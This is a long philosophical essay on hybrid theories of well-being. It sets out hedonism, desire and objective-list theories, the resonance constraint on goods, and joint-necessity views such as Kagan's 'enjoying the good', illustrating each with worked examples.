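# Hybrid theories of well-being and the requirement that goods be endorsed

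## Theories of well-being and the problem that hybrid theories address

Hybrid theories of well-being are accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Most of their defenders think a life goes well when it contains something worth having, such as friendship or knowledge, and the person enjoys it, wants it or cares about it. Philosophers have proposed a number of such theories since the 1980s, mostly because they were dissatisfied with three older accounts, each of which seemed partly right.

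Well-being here means what is good for a person in itself, which differs from other kinds of goodness. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Moral goodness also differs from well-being. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, describes a student, Korva, who becomes convinced that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and gives it up. She enjoys her meals less, drifts from her friends and loses some of her health. If her moral reasoning is right, her life is morally better but worse for her than it would have been.

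The words "in itself" separate well-being from things that merely help bring it about. To tell the two apart, Heathwood imagines someone getting a thing without its usual effects. A person with no teeth gains nothing from seeing the dentist, and a lottery winner who immediately loses all the money gains nothing from winning. Health looks like a harder case, so Heathwood compares two versions of a man who lies in a coma for two days and then dies. In one version he is otherwise in perfect health; in the other he also has a slightly bruised kidney. Heathwood can see no way in which the man with the sound kidney is better off, and concludes that health is good only for what it makes possible. Something that makes a life go better in itself is a constituent of well-being, and a theory of well-being is an attempt to identify the constituents and explain why they are constituents.

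### The three standard theories

Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, and most philosophers still use this classification.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended chiefly on its duration and intensity. The great strength of hedonism is that, on this view, nothing benefits a person unless it means something to them, since people already respond to their own pleasures. Its weakness is that the source of the pleasure makes no difference. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experience for life, such as that of writing a great novel, while the user did none of it. Many people would refuse to plug in and think they would be right to, even considering only their own good.

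In its simplest version, as Heathwood (2014) states it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the desire theory says that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. Economists helped make the theory popular because choices reveal preferences and there is no good way to measure pleasure. The theory also handles Nozick's experience machine well, since someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't actually write one on the machine. It still makes each person's good depend on that person's own outlook. However, the theory faces a problem because people can want anything at all.

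Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. These are called objective goods because their value does not come from anyone's wanting or liking them. A theorist can choose the items on the list to fit our firmest convictions about what is worth having. But the list stays the same no matter how little its items appeal to the person whose good it is supposed to describe, and critics have called such theories élitist for that reason.

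The disagreement rests on a question that Heathwood adapts from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Do we want friendship because it is good for us, or is it good for us because we want it? Subjectivists give the second answer. They hold that a thing benefits a person only through that person's favoring attitudes, which include liking, wanting, enjoying, valuing and any other positive stance. Objectivists deny that this is true of every good.

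### Wanting things that seem to do no good

Foolish desires are not in themselves a problem for desire theorists. If a man wants to ride a motorcycle at high speed while drunk, they can say that the ride is good for him in itself but very bad for him in its likely results, because a crash would frustrate most of his other desires. Parfit's example of an addict is a little harder to handle. The addict wakes every morning with an overwhelming desire for a drug that gives no pleasure and is always available. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, each day of addiction adds to the addict's well-being. Parfit's solution is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. On this view, a person who would rather not be an addict gains nothing from taking the drug.

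That remedy does not address the case of a person whose settled preference, about the whole of life, is for something pointless. The standard example comes from *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised edition; first published in 1971), which imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is clever and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls first looked for another explanation, perhaps a neurosis that makes the man avoid human company. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and no feasible treatment would change him, Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for him. Parfit used the example as an objection. In his version, the man knows that he could make great advances in a useful branch of applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. It is hard to believe that a life of counting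 grass is better for him.

In Rawls's version, the man enjoys counting, so anyone who feels that it benefits him may be thinking of the pleasure, which a hedonist would also count as a benefit. Kraut (1994), in *Desire and the Human Good*, supplied a case that works without pleasure. A man wants to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt, and spends his winters doing so with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, suggests adding that he takes no pleasure in any of this. The desire theorist then has to say that every icicle he knocks down makes his life better, simply because he wants to knock it down. Kraut thought that none of them does. His general objection is that desire theorists take people's desires too much as they find them, and so have no way to ask whether a desire is worth fulfilling.

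Subjectivists such as Heathwood reply that the grass counter's life has little meaning, but that a meaningless life can still benefit the person who leads it. Perhaps when we sense that something has gone wrong, we are mistaking a judgment about meaning for one about well-being. This reply is fairly plausible for the grass counter, who enjoys what he does. It would be implausible for the icicle fanatic if he got no pleasure, because he would then seem to gain nothing. Still, some philosophers will insist that he benefits from getting what he wants, and further argument is unlikely to change their minds.

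The economist Amartya Sen described a more realistic case that raises a related worry. Destitute people may survive by learning to enjoy small mercies and to want very little, and a desire theorist seems bound to count that as a success. Heathwood replies that almost nobody becomes wholly unbothered by destitution, so a beggar who finds steady work will nearly always have a better life by the desire theorist's own measure. This is a good reply about public policy, which was Sen's concern. As a defense of the theory, however, it faces Parfit's earlier objection that anyone who grants that a theory would give the wrong answer in an imagined case has given up the theory, however well it does in actual cases.

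### Why better information may not help

The usual repair is to idealize desires by counting only those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and made no mistakes. Sometimes this is plainly an improvement. A young man raised in a monastery from early childhood may choose to stay because he has no idea what working as a cook or a gardener outside would be like, so his choice is weak evidence of which life would be best for him.

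Woodard gives two reasons why idealizing may not be enough. One is that the icicle fanatic has not made a mistake, since he knows what icicles are and what becomes of them. The grass counter shows this even more clearly, because Rawls's theory already idealized. It identified a person's good with the plan of life he would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. The grass counter passes that test, so Rawls felt obliged to accept that counting grass is good for him.

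The other reason is a suspicion that idealizers are objectivists without admitting it. There seems to be no reason to prefer the desires of a better-informed self unless some things are worthier of desire than others and information helps us see which. Parfit illustrates the difficulty with Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who considered the proposal that a man's good is what he would now want if he foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick saw that this proposal was attractive because it involves no judgment of value, but he rejected it and said that a person's ultimate good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This rules out the bizarre cases, but only by assuming that we have good reason to want some things and good reason not to want others, and the things we have good reason to want may well be those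 on an objective list.

The suspicion is not conclusive, because a desire theorist can care about information for a more modest reason. Someone who wants a thing under a false description may not want what they will actually get. David Sobel, a defender of subjectivism, has answered the charge at length. But this reason does not change what the theory implies about the icicle fanatic, so the first difficulty remains even if the second can be met.

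### Having good things and getting nothing from them

Objective lists avoid this problem, since icicles and lawns do not appear on them, but they face another. Hurka (2019) observes in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* that if enough knowledge, achievement and virtue make a life go extremely well, it can go extremely well with no pleasure and no fulfilled desire. Shelly Kagan, who explores a hybrid theory, is among those who find this hard to believe, because a person might have everything on the list and still be miserable.

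The more telling examples are people who are doing tolerably well but to whom some particular good means nothing. Misery is a weaker test because the philosopher James Griffin's list includes enjoyment alongside accomplishment, autonomy, understanding and deep personal relations, so a miserable person lacks something on it. Heathwood's Ira is a contented man who likes hiking, baseball and classical music, all of them alone. Through his twenties he kept up friendships because people had told him that he should. He never enjoyed them, and they never brought him anything else he wanted. When he finally let them lapse, he wondered why he had waited. Heathwood concludes that the friendships did Ira no good at all. Woodard calls this the alienation objection, after an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton.

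Objectivists can question the example. Guy Fletcher has pointed out that some goods are partly made up of favoring attitudes. If friendship requires real affection, then Ira perhaps had only the outward form of it in his twenties, and a list that includes friendship does not imply that he had that good. This defense is harder to make for knowledge. Another of Heathwood's characters, Doualy, dutifully takes a course in medieval Japanese history because an eminent philosopher has put knowledge on a list of goods. She learns the material, so she certainly has the knowledge, but she has no interest in it, never finds a use for it and is never glad to have it. Woodard adds that the defense may be inadequate even where it applies, because a person can have a good that consists of favoring attitudes and still not care about having it. For example, someone may be happy but not value happiness.

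### The hybrid proposal

Parfit thought that some hedonists had reasoned badly from examples like these. They asked whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be worth anything to a person who did not enjoy it and did not want it to continue. They answered no, and concluded that all the value lay in the enjoyment. That follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts would have separately. Parfit suggested that the parts might have little or no value separately but great value together, in which case hedonists and objective-list theorists had each seen "only half of the truth".

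On the most common hybrid theory, a thing makes a person's life go better if, and only if, it is objectively good and the person engages with it by enjoying, wanting or pursuing it. This excludes counting grass, which is not objectively good, and Doualy's history course, which Doualy does not enjoy, want or pursue.

A simpler response is pluralism, the view that well-being has more than one kind of constituent. A pluralist can put pleasure on the list next to knowledge and friendship, and hold that a life with only one sort of good is missing something. Hurka doubts that this fully meets the original complaints. If goods simply add up, a life of nothing but eating chocolate and rolling in mud could still be ideal, provided the pleasures were intense enough. A pluralist can reduce this problem by making each good count for more when a person has had little of it compared with the others. Even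 then, a life with an immense quantity of mindless pleasure could in theory be best, though for most people in most circumstances the best available life would be mixed.

Woodard distinguishes hybrid theories from pluralist ones by separating the question of which things are constituents of well-being from the question of what explains why they are constituents. He calls whatever figures in that explanation a factor. The answers to the two questions can vary independently. A hedonist and a desire theorist might agree that pleasant experiences are the only constituents, but the hedonist says they are good because they are pleasant, and the desire theorist says they are good because people want them. Pluralists hold that there are several kinds of constituent, whereas hybrid theorists hold that there are several factors and can consistently accept just one kind of constituent, such as enjoying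 something good.

An example adapted from Hurka shows how the pluralist and hybrid views differ. Two women spend an hour reading poetry. The first delights in the poems. The second is bored by them but is eating chocolate, which she enjoys just as much. If a pluralist gives one point for an hour of poetry and one for an hour of pleasure of that strength, whatever its object, both women score two. On the hybrid proposal, only the first woman's reading benefits her, because the reader must take pleasure in the poems themselves and the second woman's pleasure is in the chocolate.

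The two kinds of theory can overlap, since a hybrid theorist may also believe that well-being has several constituents. Not every hybrid theorist requires both halves of the condition. On Woodard's account, hybrid theorists share the weaker idea that how much one factor adds to a person's well-being depends on the other factors present. Requiring both halves is the strictest version of this idea.

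## The resonance constraint and its versions

Cases like those of Ira and Doualy, who have a supposed good and get nothing from it, are the main reason for thinking that well-being requires engagement. Many philosophers take such cases to illustrate the resonance constraint, the general principle that a thing can be good for a person only if it connects with that person's favoring attitudes. They usually cite a few sentences from Peter Railton's 1986 paper *Facts and Values*, but disagree about what those sentences require.

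Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, quotes Railton's passage on resonance. Railton claimed that what is good in itself for a particular person must have a connection with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if the person were rational and aware. To imagine otherwise, Railton wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Someone is alienated in this sense if a thing supposedly benefits them but in no way appeals to them. Railton did not think that every judgment about what is good or right must find some resonance in the people to whom it applies.

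Railton does not specify how close the connection must be, or whether a person has to want the thing, like it or judge it worthwhile. The words "would find" allow for people who do not yet find it attractive, and "intolerably" suggests that some alienation is tolerable. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The grass counter loves counting blades of grass, so the activity meets the condition, but it doesn't follow that counting is good for him. Someone who believes in objective goods can therefore accept the constraint too.

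### Valuing, wanting and feeling

In 2017, Dale Dorsey proposed a much stricter version of the constraint, on which an object, event or state of affairs is good for someone only if that person has the right sort of valuing attitude toward that very thing. Valuing something requires more than wanting or liking it, since a person can crave another cigarette and see nothing valuable in smoking it. Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint, better known as an argument against paternalism, is similarly demanding.

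Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, argues that Dorsey's version excludes far too much. A person might spend a whole life eating, dancing, reading and playing, and enjoy all of it, but never take the required valuing attitude toward these experiences. On the strict version, that life contains no well-being and is no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo finds it far more plausible that the enjoyment did the person at least some good. The same method works against most theories, because for almost any proposed good we can imagine someone odd enough not to value it, and one such person would show that it isn't good for everyone. Infants, cats and dogs are a further difficulty, since they seem unable to value anything.

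A defender of the strict version could accept all this and reject the theories it excludes. Fanciullo replies that hedonism, desire theories and objective lists have lasted because each captures something people firmly believe about well-being, and that the strict version has less support than they do. This seems right for a constraint that requires valuing. But the example of someone who loves dancing counts less against a constraint that liking or enjoying can also satisfy, because that person already has a favoring attitude toward dancing.

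Fanciullo rejects wanting as the attitude the constraint requires, though it might seem a better candidate than valuing because infants and animals want things. He cites the philosopher Warren Quinn's invented character Radio Man, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. Radio Man has no wish to hear music and sees nothing appealing in what he does. If a desire is simply a disposition to bring something about, he has one, but satisfying it does him no good. Fanciullo's own example is Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. She goes to yet another pointless meeting on purpose, so she must have some motive, but nothing about the meeting attracts her.

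Fanciullo's diagnosis is that Ann and Radio Man lack feeling. He therefore proposes that a thing is good in itself for a person only if having it involves what he calls affective engagement. This covers any response that feels positive, such as pleasure, liking, certain moods and wanting that has some warmth in it. The feeling need not be about the good itself. Someone who does not value friendship may still have had years of joy and affection because of friends, and Fanciullo sees nothing intolerable in saying that those friendships were good for that person. Saying the same about Ann's family would be intolerable, because nothing connected with it appeals to her.

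To find out what this excludes, Fanciullo asks whether any possible person could have a proposed good without being engaged. Pleasure passes this test easily. A theory that counts the satisfaction of every desire fails because of Radio Man, but one restricted to desires that involve feeling passes. Friendship and play pass, while knowledge and religion fail. A list can pass as a whole if its author chooses the items carefully, and Fanciullo thinks Guy Fletcher's does. Its items are achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and Fletcher says they all involve the person's favoring attitudes.

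The result for knowledge helps hybrid theorists. Fanciullo's test shows only that a piece of knowledge is not good for a person who is unmoved by it. That refutes a list theory on which knowledge benefits everyone who has it, but a hybrid theorist already believes that Doualy's history course did nothing for her and could have benefited an enthusiast. I am less confident about the friendship example. The person who does not value friendship may have benefited from the joy and affection her friendships produced, rather than from the friendships themselves, and Fanciullo's description of the case does not separate the two.

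### Idealized attitudes and the time of the benefit

In the 1986 paper, Railton held that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. He did not require the actual person to be attracted to it. Suppose a fully informed Ari would want the actual Ari to take dancing lessons, but the actual Ari has no interest in dancing. It is not obvious that the lessons resonate with Ari just because an improved version of Ari favors them.

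Connie Rosati tried to solve this problem in 1996 with two-tier internalism. Internalism here is the claim that something can be good for a person only if it is necessarily connected to that person's responses. Rosati held that a person's good must suit them and be able to move them. On the two-tier view, roughly, the lessons can be good for Ari only if Ari would care about them under ideal conditions and the actual Ari cares about what those conditions would reveal. Dancing could therefore be good for Ari before Ari wants to dance, provided Ari regards their better-informed self as worth listening to. If that self's opinions mean nothing to Ari, they do not determine Ari's good.

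Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, regards Rosati's formulation as the most influential but thinks philosophers should look instead at how people respond to goods they already have. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer. Writing gives Samia no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained. She doesn't think it important and does it only to earn a living. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for her. Hawkins concludes that something is good for a person at a time only if the person has some positive response to it at that time, whether a sensation, a feeling or a favorable judgment.

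That simple condition needs two changes. First, a friendship can be good for someone even when they are not thinking about it, so Hawkins allows an ongoing engagement to count if it regularly shows in positive thoughts or feelings. Second, many desire theorists believe that a satisfied desire can benefit someone who never learns it was satisfied. To allow for this view, Hawkins requires only that the person would have responded positively if they had been aware of the thing, with everything else about them unchanged. This is a much smaller idealization than Railton's, which also changes what else the person knows and how well they reason.

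Hawkins applies the condition only to goods that a person already has. Maria, another of her characters, has the talent to flourish as a writer but must first get through excruciating years of training. Persevering is good for Maria as a means to goods that she will respond to later, so she need not find the prospect attractive now. The restriction is sensible because the best course for some people involves changing a great deal about themselves, and they may be unable to see its appeal beforehand.

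A harder case is a man so severely depressed that he responds positively to nothing. The constraint implies that his family's love does him no good in itself while the depression lasts, and many people will find this hard to accept. Hawkins notes that the case is more extreme than real depression, since even severely depressed people seldom lose every positive response. Treatment can also be good for him as a means. But neither point shows that the love benefits him now, and anyone who feels sure that it does has a reason to reject the constraint.

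### Pleasure and other goods that may contain an attitude

Pleasure seems to be the good people are least likely to be indifferent to, but whether it satisfies the constraint depends on what makes an experience a pleasure. On attitudinal theories, an experience is a pleasure because the person likes or wants it, so a favoring attitude is always present. Felt-quality theories hold that an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, which appears to leave room for pleasures that the person having them does not welcome.

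Hawkins thinks that in practice there are no such pleasures. She says that people who feel ashamed of a pleasure, or think it inappropriate, still welcome it at a lower level. She describes this welcoming as an involuntary reaction that comes with the pleasure and lasts exactly as long. If she is right, a hedonist can hold that pleasure is a matter of feeling, and every pleasure will still meet Hawkins's condition.

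It is not clear that she is right. If welcoming is an attitude, a person could presumably feel pleasure without welcoming it. Something similar seems to happen in pain asymbolia, where people report pain but are indifferent to it. Very faint or very prolonged pleasures might also leave people indifferent. If welcoming is instead another feeling, it would not connect the pleasure with anything the person favors, because a person could be indifferent to that feeling too. Hawkins's account may well describe nearly all human pleasure, but the constraint is supposed to hold without exception.

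Attitudinal theories have a different problem. If a pleasure is a sensation together with a welcoming response, then Hawkins's condition seems to require people to welcome both the sensation and their own welcoming response to it. She finds this implausible and suggests that a hedonist could settle for a modified condition, which a mental state meets if it includes a welcoming response.

The same question comes up for any theory on which attitudes help to make things good. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, remarks that most subjectivists can agree that having a cat is good for a person who loves cats. They can still disagree about whether the good is having the cat, which the person's love makes good, or the combination of loving cats and having one. Dorsey's version fits the first answer, since the cat lover values having a cat. On the second answer, it would require the cat lover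 to value the combination, and plenty of people who love their cats have never formed any attitude toward that. Fanciullo points out that a desire theory can fail Dorsey's version in the same way, since someone may want many things without valuing the satisfaction of their desires.

Hybrid theorists face this choice too. If a reader benefits from the combination of a fine poem and her delight in it, requiring her to favor the combination as well would be excessive. It is natural to say that her delight in the poem already provides the resonance. Fanciullo's constraint and Hawkins's modified condition both allow this answer, but Dorsey's wording does not.

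### Single instances and kinds

Versions of the constraint also differ on whether a person must favor each instance of a good or only goods of that kind. Suppose David has built his life around learning. He does an hour of research every night and is nearly always glad to have learned something. One day, ill with flu, he reads an encyclopedia entry and has no favoring attitude toward having learned what it says. Joe has never had any interest in learning. If the constraint applies to each instance, David's reading that day benefits him no more than it would benefit Joe. Yet it seems wrong to call David intolerably alienated from something so central to his life.

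A defender of the stricter reading could say that the entry will do David good when he recovers and is glad to know what it says. That would be a small concession in a case like this one. But there is a more general reason to look for a looser reading. A good formulation of the constraint should preserve Railton's worry and appeal to people with different theories of well-being. It should also exclude some theories without being so close to subjectivism that only subjectivists would accept it. Requiring an attitude toward every instance is nearly the same as the subjectivist's own claim, so others are unlikely to accept it.

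If the constraint requires only that David favor knowledge as a kind, it gives the answer many people will want about the encyclopedia. This version would also help a felt-quality hedonist, who could admit that some pleasures are unwelcome and point out that nearly everyone likes pleasure in general. But any instance belongs to many kinds. David values knowledge, but he may have no interest in the history of drainage. Someone who treasures friendship may get nothing from a particular friend. If the relevant kind is as broad as "friendship", the constraint permits a theory on which that friendship benefits them anyway, which is close to what seemed wrong in Ira's case.

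Some looser versions do not require an attitude even toward the kind. One requires only that the connection between the good and the person's attitudes be more than a coincidence. Suppose Bea thinks keeping bees is pointless and wishes she didn't have to do it, but the work always makes her feel calm, and she welcomes the calm. Cici finds the same work frustrating and enjoys only the back massage her partner gives her while she does it. Something about bee-keeping itself explains Bea's calm, but nothing about it explains Cici's enjoyment, so on this version bee-keeping resonates only with Bea. Bee-keeping does seem to suit Bea better than Cici. But if we imagine Bea keeping bees without the calm, as Heathwood imagined a visit to the dentist without its usual effects, it is hard to see what she gains, so bee-keeping looks like a means to something she likes.

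Another version requires only that the person could come to care about the good without changing beyond recognition. This excludes very little, since most people could probably come to care about classical music. Doualy could probably come to care about medieval Japan, so this version doesn't explain why her course did her no good. A hybrid theorist who relies on her case needs a stricter constraint.

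### Whether the constraint supports subjectivism

Subjectivists have used the constraint mainly to argue against rival theories. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, lists it among three objections that have left hedonism with few defenders. Alwood replies that the label covers several claims. One is that a good must fit the person, which is too vague to refute anything. Another is that people have authority over their own good, so that nothing benefits them unless they deem it good. Objectivists deny this, so it cannot be used as an argument against them. Alwood examines the two remaining claims, about alienation and feeling, more closely.

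Alwood argues that every theory of well-being must allow for some alienation. In one example, John is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. Each time one of his everyday desires is satisfied, he says that it does nothing for him. A desire theorist has to conclude that John keeps benefiting without noticing. A hedonist could describe a similar man who dismisses his own pleasures. The example shows that people can be badly mistaken about their own good. But it may not trouble Railton, because John does want the things he gets, and Railton required that people be attracted to what benefits them, not that they judge correctly what is beneficial.

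Alwood anticipates this reply and grants that John may not be completely alienated. A subjectivist could then make the weaker claim that nothing benefits a person who is *completely* alienated from it. But a felt-quality hedonist can accept that claim too, since plausibly nobody is completely alienated from an experience that feels good to them. The weaker claim therefore gives subjectivists no advantage over this kind of objectivist, though it still counts against a list theory on which knowledge benefits people who are entirely indifferent to it.

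Willem van der Deijl, whose argument Alwood compares with his own, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when the attraction must occur. Take a schoolboy who cares only about computer games, but whose desires over his whole life would be better satisfied if he studied. Neither studying nor the adult life it leads to appeals to him now. If people must be attracted to their good when they are deciding what to do, a desire theory violates the constraint. If they need to be attracted only when the benefit arrives, the theory complies, as hedonism arguably does, but the boy is still alienated from his best future when he chooses. Hawkins's treatment of Maria suggests that the second reading is right, in which case the schoolboy is not a problem for desire theorists, though the point about hedonism still holds.

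The claim about feeling is even less helpful to subjectivists. A woman may work for years to own a particular house, get it, and go on wanting and valuing it, but feel only emptiness. Her desire is satisfied, but Alwood thinks the best version of the constraint implies that the house isn't good for her, because it requires a person to have some positive feeling about whatever is good for them. That would rule out simple desire theories, and also Railton's own theory, since a person can get what their informed self would choose and feel nothing. But the requirement has a serious drawback. It implies that a real accomplishment adds nothing to a life unless the person feels something about it, and many people who would refuse Nozick's machine think accomplishment matters apart from how it feels.

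*Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) goes further and argues that no statement of the resonance idea meets the conditions needed to support subjectivism. The versions above give some reason to agree. Dorsey's version excludes most objective theories, but it comes close to the claim that attitudes are necessary for benefit, which is half of what subjectivists believe. The looser versions are easier for everyone to accept, but they are compatible with some objective theories.

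Even Dorsey's version would not establish the other half of subjectivism, that a favoring attitude can make something good for a person whatever that thing is like. Subjectivists think this is true even of attitudes that philosophers call warrantless, whose objects have no objective value that would merit them, such as a liking for one flavor over another. Someone who thinks well-being requires both an objective good and engagement with it denies that warrantless attitudes can make things good for people. That person can accept a strict resonance constraint and still insist that Kraut's icicle fanatic gains nothing.

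Cases such as Samia's and Doualy's are still evidence that engagement is necessary, and a person can find them convincing without already being a subjectivist. Dorsey thinks that such cases are not enough, because too many other intuitions conflict with the constraint, and that it needs a substantive justification. Hawkins thinks this is overstated. In her experience, people who find the constraint compelling are rarely moved by the supposed counterexamples, and she suspects that the two sides have different intuitions and that neither can argue the other out of them.

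## Theories that require both an objective good and engagement with it

A joint-necessity theory is a hybrid theory that makes both engagement and objective value necessary for a benefit. Doualy's history course fails the engagement condition, and Kraut's icicles fail the objective-value condition. In Woodard's schema for the common core of these theories, something is a constituent of a person's well-being if and only if, and because, it is objectively good and the person engages with it.

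"Only if" makes each condition necessary, and "if" makes the two sufficient together. The word "because" excludes people who accept both claims but explain them differently. Suppose people happened to enjoy only things with objective value. A hedonist could then agree that people benefit exactly when they enjoy something good, but think that the enjoyment explains the whole benefit. On a joint-necessity theory, the value of the thing enjoyed is part of the explanation.

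The schema leaves open which things are objectively good and what counts as engaging with them. Woodard observes that philosophers have worked mostly on engagement, and their accounts of it are easier to compare when applied to a single activity. Tessa plays the viola in an amateur orchestra. We can assume that playing good music with other people is objectively good, even at an amateur standard. What else must be true of Tessa for the playing to make her life go better?

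### Parfit's argument about wholes and parts

A numerical example illustrates Parfit's objection to some hedonists' reasoning. Suppose that an evening of playing music, which Tessa enjoys, is worth 10 to her. A hedonist imagines the same evening without the enjoyment, judges that it would be worth 0, and concludes that the enjoyment supplied all 10. Parfit discussed only this subtraction, but an opponent can instead keep the enjoyment and replace the music with counting blades of grass. If that evening also seems worth 0, then by the same reasoning the music supplied all 10.

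The two conclusions contradict each other. Worse, if the value of a whole is the sum of the values its parts have separately, the original evening was worth nothing, since each part is worth 0 separately. Anyone who accepts both judgments about the parts and still thinks the evening did Tessa good has to give up that assumption. Hurka points out that G. E. Moore had already rejected it in 1903, in what he called the principle of organic unities.

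The argument shows that the hedonist's inference is invalid, but not that an objective good or enjoyment is worthless alone. Many philosophers think that a joyless evening of good music, or a cheerful one spent counting blades of grass, is worth something. Parfit's phrase "little or no value" allows for a weaker theory, on which each part alone has a little value. He offered the proposal as something we might claim, without endorsing it.

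Parfit also left unclear what engagement is. Sometimes he says the person must strongly want to be doing the valuable thing, and sometimes that they must take pleasure in it. Woodard notes that Parfit could have meant either or both. The difference may have seemed small to Parfit, who had argued earlier in the appendix that what pleasures have in common is that people want them while having them. But it matters in Tessa's case, because she may badly want to be at a rehearsal and not enjoy it once she is there.

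Hurka thinks Parfit was too generous in granting that hedonists had seen half of the truth. Hedonists value pleasure simply for being pleasure, but the case of the bored poetry reader with her chocolate shows that the pleasure has to be about the valuable activity. The activity also has to be as good as the person thinks it is. If Tessa delights in how beautifully she played a solo, but she was a quarter-tone flat throughout, her pleasure is about the right sort of thing, a beautiful performance, but no such performance took place. A joint-necessity theorist must require both conditions, and Hurka finds that Parfit sometimes fails to distinguish them.

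Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, objects that Woodard's schema leaves open where the value lies. One possibility is that Tessa's playing is the constituent of her well-being, and her pleasure is only a condition that the playing must meet. Fanciullo finds this odd, because the value of the playing would then be dormant until something with no value of its own activated it. Another possibility is that her pleasure is the constituent, provided that she takes it in something good. This avoids the first problem, but makes the theory a form of hedonism that gives no value to most ordinary pleasures, which Fanciullo thinks is too harsh. Treating both the playing and the pleasure as constituents combines the two difficulties.

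Woodard allows for another reading, on which the constituent of well-being is a single complex thing, Tessa's enjoyment of the playing. This reading is the closest to Parfit's argument. It also answers Fanciullo's first complaint, because the valuable whole doesn't exist until both the playing and the enjoyment do, so the enjoyment doesn't have to release a value already present in the playing.

### Enjoying the good

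Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan both take engagement to be enjoyment. Adams argued in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) that well-being is, in the words of his *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods* (2002), "a life characterized by enjoyment of the excellent". Excellence is the goodness of whatever is worthy of love or admiration. The book's chapter *Well-being and excellence* gives as examples the beauty of a sunset or a mathematical proof, the nobility of an unselfish deed and the quality of an athletic performance. Adams explains well-being in terms of excellence, whereas most moral philosophers now treat well-being as the main kind of goodness.

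Adams is a theist who thinks that excellent things are excellent because they resemble God, but he also thinks that people of any religion or none can recognize excellence, so we can try out his account of well-being without settling the theology. His standard for excellence is not especially high. In *Responses* (2002), Adams concedes that it is hard to see how a good meal resembles God, but maintains that a good meal and a good performance of the *Brandenburg Concertos* can have a certain kinship in excellence. If a meal can qualify, so can a respectable amateur performance. Adams also remarks that orchestra members are under a social demand to turn up and try to play well. If Tessa comes only because of that demand, she does what she should, but on his account the music adds nothing to her well-being unless she enjoys it.

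Kagan (2009), *Well-being as enjoying the good*, gives a simpler formula, on which people are well off if and only if there are objective goods in their lives and they take pleasure in having them. It is not obvious which goods are "in" a life. Hurka reports that Kagan is attracted to including goods that are not states of the person, such as other people's knowledge. Tessa might then benefit from the oboist's phrasing as well as her own playing. Hurka sets this idea aside, partly because Kagan had argued earlier that a person's well-being can depend only on that person's intrinsic properties.

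Kagan requires the person to take pleasure in the good. Suppose that one evening Tessa wants to play music and does, but takes no pleasure in it. For Kagan, the evening does not add to her well-being. Hurka sees no reason for this restriction, since wanting to play music for its own sake is as suitable a response to the value of music as enjoying it. If pleasure is worth something extra, Hurka would list it as a separate good. Kagan could reply by pointing to Radio Man, who gains nothing from satisfying a desire that involves no feeling. But this reply doesn't clearly apply to Tessa, because she may still see a great deal of appeal in playing, whereas Radio Man sees none in what he does.

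In Kagan's view, the amount of well-being that results can vary with the amount of pleasure, the value of the good and the degree to which the person has it. Tessa has more of the good if she plays the difficult passages than if she mimes them. Multiplying the three is the simplest rule that gives zero whenever one is missing, though the schema doesn't require it. On that rule, a mild pleasure of 2 in a symphony worth 6 would do Tessa as much good as an intense pleasure of 6 in a slight piece worth 2, if she has both goods to the same degree.

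### Cause, belief and time

Tessa's playing well and taking pleasure in it may not be enough. Suppose she plays well on Saturday but is too anxious to notice. On Sunday a friend who wasn't there tells her, just to cheer her up, that she was splendid, and she is delighted. She is pleased about something that really happened, but her playing did not help cause her pleasure. Kagan requires the pleasure to be properly connected to the good, and Hurka says it is plausible to require further that the good be responsible for the pleasure.

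Even that condition needs refining, because the playing could cause the pleasure in a peculiar way. It might exhaust Tessa so much that she takes a stimulant, which makes her pleased with everything she has done that day. Most people would want to say that the pleasure must come from her awareness of playing well. Woodard lists what counts as the right sort of causation among the questions that Adams and Kagan both consider difficult.

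Kagan also holds that the right connection involves believing that what one enjoys is good. This excludes a player who is pleased to belong to an orchestra only because it impresses her employer. But it may exclude too much. Another player may love how the inner parts fit together and still say that the orchestra is just a bit of fun with no particular value. Hurka requires only that people enjoy a thing either for its goodness or for the properties that make it good. The second player meets this condition because the fit between the parts helps make the music good, whether or not she would describe it that way. Hurka's condition seems better, since her skepticism about value doesn't appear to stop her from benefiting from the music.

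Either condition gives these theories a moral element. Someone who delights in a good thing for what is good about it loves the good, which Kagan regards as a form of virtue. He concludes that nobody can be well off without at least some virtue, though the amount may be small and it need not be virtue toward other people. A ruthless man who truly loves chamber music has enough virtue to benefit from it.

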